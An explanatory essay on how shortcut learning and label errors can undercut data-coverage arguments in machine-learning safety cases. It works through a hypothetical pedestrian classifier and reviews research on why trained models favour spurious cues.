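# Shortcut learning and label errors as defeaters of data coverage claims

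## What a data coverage claim says, and what can defeat it

A data coverage claim is part of a safety argument for a machine-learning component. Whoever makes the claim lists the conditions in which the component has to work, shows that the data contain enough examples of each, and concludes that the component will behave safely in those conditions. For example, the maker of a pedestrian detector might cite thousands of images taken at night, in rain and in fog as evidence that the detector will find people in those conditions.

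Machine learning research has found two problems that weaken that conclusion and that a count of examples per condition does not reveal. First, data that contain every listed condition can also contain cues that merely accompany the right answer, and a model may come to rely on them. Researchers call a decision rule based on such cues a shortcut. It does well on data like the training data but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Second, the people or software that label the training examples get a measurable share of the labels wrong.

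### Safety cases, and why data carry so much weight in them

Coverage claims are usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Operators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long relied on safety cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), a team at the University of York, adapted them to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Their method has six stages, from safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment, each with a template argument. In the journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress that such an argument holds only in its stated context. For a road vehicle, the central part of that context is the operational design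 domain, the conditions in which the makers specify that the system will work.

In ordinary safety-related software, engineers break a high-level requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn each into code without guessing. A learned component lacks these detailed requirements. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, a position paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argue that the training data take their place, so anyone who wants to show that the component behaves correctly must first show that the data express what the designers meant. The paper's example is an invented system that detects whether a drone has landed on a rough strip. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce sensor readings that resemble flight but are labelled "landing", and no engineer specified how the system should handle them. If the data are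 the requirements, then a regularity in the data that nobody noticed is also a requirement, because an ordinary training procedure does not separate it from the regularities that the designers intended.

### Counting conditions

Engineers break the prose description of an operational design domain into attributes so that they have something to count. An attribute is a property of the operating conditions, such as light or weather, with a fixed set of values. A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as night, fog and open road. If d attributes have k₁, k₂, …, k_d values, there are k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d cells.

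Counting the values of each attribute separately is easier than counting combinations, but it can miss gaps in the data because difficult conditions seldom occur together. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a vehicle on high beam, in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A large collection of ordinary driving may include many examples of each condition but none of all five together. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Their road-sign example has 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign something hides), which makes 16,856 combinations. At 100 images each, a developer would need nearly 1.7 million images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and they want developers to identify the gaps and explain why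 they do not matter. They also want developers to justify the boundaries between values, such as where dusk ends and night begins, since light and fog vary continuously.

Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least a set number of examples. Write n(c, y) for the number of examples of class y in cell c, and m for the required minimum. Then

coverage = (number of cells c in which n(c, y) ≥ m for every class y) ÷ (total number of cells).

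A looser version drops the split by class, so a cell full of empty road could count as covered for detecting pedestrians. The choice of m also matters. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, used 1,000 front-camera frames from a public driving data set. Under the paper's tagging rules, two were night scenes and three had glare. That collection covers night if the minimum is one frame, but not under any minimum an engineer would want to defend.

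Some papers use "coverage" more broadly. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and the self-driving company Nuro, includes behaviour and hazards as well as conditions, and checks driving data against a list of 95 types of traffic conflict. The narrower sense, which includes only conditions, is the one that produces a clean percentage.

### A pedestrian classifier with full coverage

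A hypothetical classifier receives an image crop, a small rectangle cut from a camera picture, and decides whether the crop shows a pedestrian. In many object detectors, one stage draws boxes around things in the picture, and a similar classifier then assigns a class to the contents of each box.

The operational design domain has three attributes: light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry, rain or fog) and place (marked crossing or open road). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. The developers have 36,000 labelled crops. Half show pedestrians, and the rest show posts, bins, bushes and other objects that an earlier stage might put a box around. People tend to cross at marked crossings, so 90% of the pedestrian crops come from there, compared with only 10% of the other crops. Within each place, the crops of each class are spread evenly over the nine combinations of light and weather.

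| Cells | Pedestrian crops per cell | Other crops per cell | All crops per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked crossing (9 cells) | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Open road (9 cells) | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Total over 18 cells | 18,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |

The developers require at least 100 crops per class in each cell. The smallest count is 200, so all 18 cells pass and coverage is 100%. The data set also passes other simple checks, as the classes are equal in size, every cell holds the same number of crops, and each place supplies half of the total. Few real data sets are this orderly. But the coverage figure is coarse. If the developers had required 201 crops instead of 100, it would have been 0%, because every cell has one class with exactly 200.

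### From full cells to safe behaviour

The usual argument from such data to safety runs in four steps.

1. The developers have listed the conditions that make up the operational design domain.
2. Every cell holds enough correctly labelled examples.
3. The developers trained the model on these examples and tested it on others from the same collection, and it met its target.
4. Therefore the model behaves safely in the listed conditions.

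Few safety engineers would state the reasoning this strongly, but milder versions are easy to find. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, a guidance page on robots and autonomous systems, calls for enough training data to ensure that the trained algorithm will satisfy its safety requirements, and it includes coverage of all operating scenarios in that standard. It also warns against overfitting, where a model fits its training data closely but does worse on new data. Yildiz and colleagues claim only that training and testing a system on diverse conditions, including rare hazards, raises confidence that it will handle hazardous situations safely.

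Gaps in data coverage are good grounds for doubt. A detector trained without fog will probably do badly in fog, and a test set without night scenes cannot expose a weakness at night. But it does not follow that a lack of gaps is good grounds for confidence. Hüger remarks that coverage alone does not measure perception quality. Hawkins and colleagues deny that data alone can guarantee that the safety requirements are met. In their template, the data need only make a safe model possible, and the rest of the support has to come from training and testing evidence.

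Much then depends on the test. The third step of the argument describes the ordinary kind, a same-distribution test, which uses data drawn in the same way as the training data. For final verification, the York team want a stricter test on a separate data set that the developers never see, from a team that tries to find realistic ways of making the model fail. Keeping the data secret prevents the developers from tuning the model to the test, but it does not by itself guard against a misleading cue present in both data sets or a mistake that the labellers make in both.

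The list of conditions might be incomplete. Perhaps the weather values should include snow, or the light values should include low sun. But the argument can fail even if the 18 cells are a sensible list.

### What published guidance asks of the data

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider four properties of their data, including relevance, completeness and balance. Relevance is the match between the data and the intended domain. Aerial views of the road, for example, are not relevant to a vehicle's camera. Completeness is coverage of the domain's measurable dimensions, and is the property closest to the percentage above. Balance is how the examples are distributed over classes and over features that matter. The training data for DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure was poorly balanced, since 93.6% of it came from male patients.

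Accuracy concerns the labels. A developer might need a rule, for example, for where to mark the position of a pedestrian partly hidden by a parked car. The document reports that labelling can matter a great deal. Errors by the same model for reading retinal images fell by 30% in relative terms when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. For evidence of accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest agreement among at least three labellers, expert review of a sample, or varied data sources that make a systematic error easier to spot.

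They attach no number to any of this. Across the stages on data, training and verification, they set no limit on the share of wrong labels, although they give example figures for the model, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people. They also do not require evidence about which cues a model uses. They come closest when they discuss balance, warning that a data set with equal classes may still be biased in some critical feature, and asking for statements about both class balance and feature balance. The pedestrian data would pass a quick check against that request because its classes and places are each balanced, and the 90-to-10 split shows only when the two are counted together. They list interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its output, as a possible requirement where it affects safety. According to the University of York page,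 explainability can help developers identify what a model has learned, but the guidance likewise does not make it a condition of sufficient data.

The relevant document for cars and trucks is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024 and already lists as due for revision. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Qualcomm engineers, lists the ISO document's nine properties of a safe data set: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness includes metadata, so a night image without its "night" tag makes the data set incomplete. Independence means that information doesn't leak between data sets, as it does when a developer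 puts neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and the test data.

ISO's introduction makes a universal figure for label errors seem unlikely. Applications vary so much, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements on process or product, so it offers principles for a project-specific argument instead. A developer who wants a ceiling on label errors should expect to choose one and defend it. Abbaspour and colleagues neither set such a ceiling nor require evidence about cues, though they list spurious correlations, statistical links in the data that do not belong to the task, among the reasons verification is hard. The numbers in their paper are their own examples. One requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, which a data set could meet even if every annotation were wrong. They also found that the published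 descriptions of three widely used driving data sets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, lack quantified audits of their labels.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. It doesn't set a tolerable error rate or require evidence about which cues a model uses.

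### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

The argument from data coverage to safety is defeasible, meaning that true premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) treat all assurance arguments this way in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They write the pattern as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence and C is the claim. R, S and T are defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. The list ends with an ellipsis because nobody can list every exception. Confidence grows as engineers identify defeaters and eliminate them, or at least record the doubt that remains.

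*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim by giving a reason to think it is false. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence as unreliable. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference by pointing to a way the premises could all be true and the conclusion false.

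An observed failure in a covered condition rebuts the claim of safe behaviour there. Suppose the pedestrian classifier misses people on the open road, at night, in fog, where the developers claimed safe behaviour and the data include 200 pedestrian crops. The number of misses needed to rebut the claim depends on what "safe" means in it. If the requirement were the 0.93 accuracy from the York example, 14 misses among 200 test pedestrians would still satisfy it, so a single miss would refute only a claim of perfection. A rebuttal also doesn't identify the cause, which might be a shortcut, bad labels, or fog so thick that the camera records almost nothing of the pedestrians.

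Whether anyone finds rebutting evidence depends on which data they test. Hüger ran a small, ready-made detector on 200 frames picked at random and on 200 picked for risky features such as distant or partly hidden pedestrians. The share of frames with at least one missed pedestrian and at least one risky feature was 34.0% in the random set and 98.5% in the targeted one. Part of that gap arises because the measure counts only frames with a risky feature. In the pool of 1,000 frames, 634 had none, so a random sample could score only about 37% on average even if the detector missed a pedestrian in every frame that counted. The detector was also poor, missing at least 87% of the pedestrians in each set. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which frames to audit than about how often good detectors fail.

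Label errors undermine the second step of the coverage argument, which includes the claim that the crops are "correctly labelled". If some of the 200 "pedestrian" crops from foggy nights on the open road really show signposts, the cell holds fewer pedestrians than the developers think. The test result also becomes less reliable, because the testers grade the model against labels from the same process. Wrong tags for light, weather or place put crops in the wrong cells, which makes the coverage figure itself wrong. This can happen on a large scale where software does the tagging, as in the studies by Hüger and by Yildiz and colleagues.

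A shortcut undercuts the evidence for a coverage claim. In the pedestrian data, crossing stripes go with the label "pedestrian" nine times in ten, but the stable feature, the one that determines the right answer in every condition, is the shape of a person. A classifier that responds mainly to stripes could still score respectably on a same-distribution test. That score would accurately reflect its performance on those crops, but it would be weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a person on the open road.

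Paterson and colleagues describe supervised learning as a search for a function h that approximates an unknown function f, using pairs (x, y) in which y is assumed to equal f(x). Here x is a crop and f(x) is the correct answer to whether it shows a pedestrian. A label error is a pair for which y differs from f(x), so the assumption fails. With a shortcut, the assumption may hold for every pair, but h agrees with f on most of the crops the developers have for training and testing and disagrees with f once stripes no longer predict people.

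The classification depends a little on wording. If the developers had added a premise that place carries no information about the class, their own table of counts would contradict it, and the correlation would undermine the argument instead of undercutting it. The distinction matters in practice because the developers can respond to label errors by rechecking the labels and repairing the premise, but rechecking doesn't help with the stripes, since the labels may already be right.

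## Why training prefers a shortcut to the right feature

A training set gives the right answers only for its own examples, and many different rules produce all of those answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts rules into nested groups. The largest group contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, including overfitted ones, and within those are the rules that also pass a test on data from the same distribution. This last group contains the intended rule and every shortcut, and these rules give different answers when the data distribution changes.

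Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could classify every training picture correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard network with three fully connected layers learned position. When position no longer matched class in the test pictures, its accuracy fell to chance.

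A bigger test of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. If every star in the collection sits in one of its two corners, the position rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every picture, whether the developers test a hundred or a million. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. They also doubt that collecting more data solves the problem in practice. Large, varied collections still contain systematic links between objects and their surroundings. Cows, for example, tend to stand on grass.

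D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Just changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets such things as a network's starting weights, can produce a different model. The differences show up in stress tests, which deliberately depart from the training conditions. Ten training runs on the 36,000 pedestrian crops might produce ten classifiers with the same test score, some of which rely on crossing stripes much more than others. The coverage figure would be 100% for all ten, because it describes the data, which all ten share.

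Underspecification alone would leave the choice of rule to chance. In practice, training tends to favor the shortcut, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this.

### When the right feature is perfect and the model still fails

A common explanation for why models use shortcuts is that shortcuts contain extra information. If fog hides half of a person, stripes on the road are evidence that the shape is a pedestrian, at least in data like the training data, so a statistically ideal classifier would use them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case that this doesn't explain, where the stable feature always gives the right label and the shortcut adds no information.

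They generate each example as follows:

- y is +1 or −1, each with probability ½
- z = y with probability ρ, and z = −y with probability 1 − ρ
- δ is a list of d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution
- x = [B·z, y, δ]

The model receives an input x with label y. The first number in x is the shortcut z, multiplied by a constant B greater than 1 to reproduce the common finding that networks learn shortcuts early. The second is the stable feature, which here equals y. The remaining numbers are noise, δ. In the pedestrian classifier, y would be the presence of a person's shape, z the presence of stripes, and δ the many irrelevant details of each crop.

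Puli and colleagues set d = 300 and B = 10, and drew 1,000 training examples with ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 test examples with ρ = 0.1. The shortcut therefore agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training set and 10% of the time in the test set. They trained a linear model, f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the total is positive. A model that put all its weight on the second input would score 100% on both sets. The trained model fit every training example, with a final loss of around one billionth, but even after 50,000 passes through the data it scored below 50% on the test set, which is worse than guessing.

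Puli and colleagues call the examples where z equals y the shortcut group and the rest the leftover group. On new data, the model got about 90% of the shortcut group right but only about 30% of the leftover group. The leftover group makes up 90% of the test, so overall accuracy there is about 36%. In a test with the same distribution as the training data, the leftover group would make up only 10% of examples and overall accuracy would be about 84%, so developers with a target of 80% would pass the model.

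### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Puli and colleagues used the usual one for classification, called cross-entropy or log-loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·f(x).

The quantity m, called the margin, is positive when the model is right, and is then larger the further the model's output is from zero. The loss is about 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at a margin of 5, and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Because the loss never reaches zero, gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, keeps making the weights larger even after the model gets every training example right.

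As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 and the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as the second. Further training therefore acts almost entirely to raise the smallest margins. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear model is trained on data that a linear rule can separate, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

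A preference for short weight vectors favors the shortcut. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on the second input, so its squared length is 1. A model that uses the shortcut can get the same margin in the shortcut group with a weight of 1/B on the first input. For B = 10, the squared length is 0.01. This weight gives the leftover group a margin of −1, which the model has to raise by 2 in some other way.

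The model can fit the leftover examples by memorising their noise. When there are many noise inputs, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so weights built from the leftover examples' noise raise the margins of those examples a lot and barely affect the rest. With k leftover examples and d noise inputs, this adds roughly 4k/d to the squared length of the weights. For 10 leftover examples and 10,000 noise inputs, the squared length is about 0.014 (0.01 for the shortcut and 0.004 for the noise), compared with 1 for the stable feature. This estimate ignores the noise weights' effect on the shortcut group, which is too small to close the gap.

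The max-margin solution can combine the shortcut, the stable feature and memorised noise. Puli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the shortcut still contributes more to the output than the stable feature does if the training set is large enough, k is less than a tenth of its size, d is large enough relative to k, and B is large enough relative to √(d/k). Under these conditions, the model does no better than chance on new examples from the leftover group, because the memorised noise does not recur in them and the shortcut, on average, pulls their output to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

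The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it is hard to check against a real data set, and even the experiment may not meet its conditions. One condition is that d be at least C₁·k·log(3n), where n is the number of training examples. With n = 1,000 and k around 100, k·log(3n) is about 800, so d = 300 qualifies only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The experiment is therefore separate evidence for the effect. Puli and colleagues also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units on similar data, and it too stayed below 50% on the test after 40,000 passes.

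This linear model learned the shortcut even though it had only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples. Researchers had often blamed shortcut learning on models with more weights than examples, since such models can memorise anything, but this one needed to memorise only the leftover group of about 100 examples. The standard remedy for memorising, a penalty on large weights, helped little in a similar experiment with 800 inputs. Test accuracy reached about 50% at the best setting, and stronger penalties made the results worse, because when weights must stay small, a model gains more from using the shortcut than from using the stable feature.

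### Changing the loss

A model that used only the stable feature would have the same margin on every example, but the max-margin solution has unequal margins because it requires only that each be at least 1. Puli and colleagues proved that, when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, a linear model with equal margins on all the examples must rely on the stable feature alone. Any weight on the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and the noise weights cannot even them out across so many examples.

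They therefore tried four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. The simplest adds a penalty on the size of the output:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ·f(x)².

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18 and rises beyond it, so training tends to bring all the margins towards that value. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed the same penalty, called spectral decoupling, for different reasons. On the artificial data, the penalty raised the linear model's test accuracy from below 50% to 100%.

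Results on real data were more modest. Puli and colleagues used three standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to identify the type of bird, and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic language, and the shortcut is mentions of particular demographic groups. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. The ranges below span their four losses, and each result is an average of two training runs.

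| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, tuned with knowledge of the groups | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| New losses, tuned with knowledge of the groups | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary loss, tuned without it | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| New losses, tuned without it | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat the ordinary one on every benchmark, so the margin probably matters outside the artificial data. But they still left between a sixth and a third of the worst group misclassified, which suggests that margins are only part of the explanation. The lower half of the table is closer to the situation of a developer who has not yet thought of the shortcut, because tuning with knowledge of the groups requires someone to have identified and labelled the cue.

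With the ordinary loss, changing two routine settings, the learning rate (the size of each step) and the weight penalty, also moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points. The photographs and labels stayed the same, so a developer could not have predicted the result from a description of the data alone.

### Two kinds of skew

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur had earlier asked why a linear model would use a shortcut when the stable features are enough. They found two separate causes, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

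Geometric skew concerns how hard the examples are to separate. The examples where the shortcut agrees with the label are the majority, and the rest are the minority. The skew depends on the lengths of two weight vectors that use only stable features. The first is the shortest that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The second is the shortest that gives the minority that margin and only has to keep the majority on the right side of the boundary. If the second length divided by the first is close to 0, the max-margin solution must put substantial weight on the shortcut, which supplies the margin on the majority. If the ratio is close to 1, the shortcut can do little to shorten the weight vector, and its weight must be small. In practice the second vector is usually short when the minority is small, since a model can fit a few examples through their individual quirks.

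This theorem is also about linear models. Puli and colleagues object that it proves less than it may seem to, because a model can put some weight on a shortcut without making mistakes. They trained a linear model that put weight on the shortcut and still got every new leftover example right. Their own theorem covers the more serious case, where the shortcut outweighs the stable feature.

Statistical skew comes from the numbers of examples and from the fact that training has to stop at some point. Take a model with just two inputs, f = a·y + b·z, where the shortcut z again agrees with the label 90% of the time and there is no noise. The max-margin solution has b = 0. But at the very start of training the loss pushes a up with a strength of 0.5 and b with a strength of 0.4, because the shortcut is right in 90% of examples and wrong in 10%. Later, b settles where the pull of the majority balances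 the pull of the minority:

0.9·e^(−b) = 0.1·e^b, which gives b = ½·ln 9 ≈ 1.1.

Meanwhile a keeps growing, but only logarithmically. It is roughly ln(0.6t), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The shortcut has about 17% as much weight as the stable feature at t = 1,000 and still has about 8% at t = 1,000,000, so a thousand times more training only halves its relative weight. The shortcut causes no errors in this example because a stays larger than b. It could cause errors when the stable feature gives a weak signal, such as when fog hides most of a person.

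### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues instead study what happens to the learning signal once a model has found one good feature. With the log-loss, an example with a margin of 0 pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.5. At a margin of 5 the strength is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker. If stripes alone give most of the pedestrian crops a large margin, those crops contribute almost nothing to learning the shape of a person, even though each crop shows a person. The crops where stripes mislead still push hard, but there are few of them and the model may fit them by memorising.

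For their formal definition, let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data, and rⱼ the model's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

drⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

which means that making the first feature stronger leaves the model less responsive to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network, whose training behaves like that of a linear model.

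Their smallest demonstration uses points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line separates the two classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then learns a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignores the vertical axis. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

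In CelebA, blond men make up 1,387 of about 162,000 training photographs, or 0.85%. A network that Pezeshki and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 94.6% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 40.4% of the photographs of blond men. With their penalty, the average fell to 91.6% and accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%. Their version of the penalty had four settings to tune, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training on the same task when they tuned it for the worst group, so tuning could also explain much of the gain over 40.4%.

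Another of their experiments used handwritten digits, split into a low class and a high class. They coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The model trained ordinarily scored 23.7% on the test, and the one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. But the penalised model had still learned the colour cue. When they removed the digits and left only the colours, it was wrong about 90% of the time, just like the ordinary model. It did better on coloured digits because it had also learned shape, and its predictions usually followed shape over colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also caution that everyone who uses this benchmark tunes on the test data, which a developer could not do for conditions that have not yet occurred.

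Unlike the data of Puli and colleagues, the digits include deliberate label errors. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the recorded label just 75% of the time and colour predicts it better. Relying on colour is then the best strategy for the training data, so label errors can make a useless cue informative.

The two groups disagree about why the penalty works. Pezeshki and colleagues' starvation theorem requires the training examples to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty works perfectly on their artificial examples, which are far from perpendicular because the large shortcut value makes many of them point in similar directions. Evening out the margins explains this success, but the starvation theorem does not. The informal idea of starvation, that the model stops learning from easy examples, may still be right for networks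 that neither theorem covers.

### Simple features first

Some features need a more complicated rule than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A single colour threshold works for all but polar bears, while shape is nearly perfect but needs a much more complicated boundary. They define a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature needs one piece if its positive values all mean one class and its negative values all mean the other, and two if one class sits in the middle of the range and the other at both ends.

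They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on an artificial data set with one feature of each type, relies on the simpler feature even though either one is enough to get every label right. The weights on the simpler feature grow to roughly √d times those on the other, where d is the number of inputs, and the other weights hardly move from their starting values.

In one of their experiments, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. When the researchers swapped the photographs at random, the outputs were practically unchanged, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. The networks were also just as confident when the digit and the photograph disagreed, so developers could not rely on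 lower confidence to reveal the conflict.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each of several complex ones was right 100% of the time. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%, so they had enough capacity and data. Combining several networks didn't help, because they all relied on the same simple feature. A shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. But a developer who saw 95% would have no reason to suspect a shortcut, because a 5% error rate has many ordinary causes.

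These results depend on data that the researchers built for the purpose. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to real data, which also requires assuming that misleading cues tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on partly artificial data to the lack of a rigorous general definition of a feature, and supplies a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the shortcut and the stable feature are equally simple, since each is a single input, so simplicity cannot explain the preference for the shortcut. They also argue that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why the better feature fails to catch up later.

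### Predictive or easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the other accounts tend to run together. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, which depends on such things as how large it is in an image. They then measure shortcut bias as

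bias = (model's reliance on the shortcut) − (an ideal classifier's reliance on it).

The subtraction matters because an ideal classifier will sometimes use the shortcut too.

In their artificial data the intended feature predicts the label 90% of the time. When they made the shortcut much more available, deep networks relied on it too much even when it predicted the label only 85% of the time, and adding layers made this worse. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, and with some simplifying assumptions, they derived the exchange rate. Write a for a feature's availability and μ for how far apart it holds the two classes, which rises with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the intended feature when

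a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(intended) × μ(intended).

Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to μ of about 1.04 and 1.28, so this idealised network favours the shortcut once it is about 24% more available than the right feature. The condition shows which feature the network favours, but not how badly a real network would do. The clearest cases in their experiments used a shortcut 64 times more available.

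They also proved that linear models have no such bias. The linear model of Puli and colleagues fails badly, but in a different set-up. The data of Hermann and colleagues contain no noise inputs, so a linear model has no easy way to memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Their proof also treats the data as a distribution rather than a finite sample. Real image datasets are finite and contain plenty of irrelevant detail to memorise, so in these respects they are more like the data of Puli and colleagues.

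The account of availability carries over to images. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even where it was less predictive than the square's. On Waterbirds images, as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. This is discouraging for a pedestrian detector, because the road takes up much more of a typical picture than a distant person does.

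### Larger and pretrained models

None of these theorems applies directly to a large pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge general collection of data before a developer adapts it to a task. The proofs cover linear models, networks with one hidden layer, and networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. Pretraining might reduce the advantage of the stripes by making the shape of a person easy to extract, or it might increase that advantage by making road markings easy to extract.

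These works suggest that pretraining does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues saw the same reliance on backgrounds in image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a study in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, could beat chance at picking the right line of argument just by detecting words such as "not". BERT is tiny by current standards, though, so the finding is weak evidence of how often today's models do the same.

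More recent theory still deals with small cases. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) covers linear networks and some others, and includes a way to measure a shortcut's availability. Measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed more closely with the label, so the two properties that Hermann and colleagues separated are not independent in practice. Where several shortcuts compete, the measure cannot detect one that the network learns later than another. In Waterbirds, for example, most of the training images show land birds, and that imbalance became a second shortcut. A developer who had used the measure to find the background cue could still have missed the imbalance.

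## Why a correlation survives full coverage

All 18 cells of the pedestrian data pass the coverage check, yet the rule "marked crossing means pedestrian" is right for 90% of the crops. It is right on 16,200 of the 18,000 crops at crossings, where it always predicts "pedestrian", and on 16,200 of the 18,000 on the open road, where it always predicts "no pedestrian".

The coverage check allows this correlation because it sets a minimum count for each class in each cell but does not set their proportions. With 2,000 crops per cell and a minimum of 100 per class, a cell can hold anything from an even split to 1,900 crops of one class and 100 of the other. Place could therefore predict the label with 50% to 95% accuracy while coverage stayed at 100%. In general, if each cell holds N crops and the minimum is m, a cue can predict the label correctly for up to 1 − m/N of them. Collecting more data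 under the same minimum raises this limit, which reaches 99.5% at 20,000 crops per cell.

A trained classifier would probably use both place and shape. Suppose it is right on 99% of the crops where place and label agree, meaning people at crossings and other objects on the open road, and on 70% of the crops where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.891 + 0.070 = 96.1%.

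This classifier misses 1% of the pedestrians at crossings and 30% of the pedestrians on the open road.

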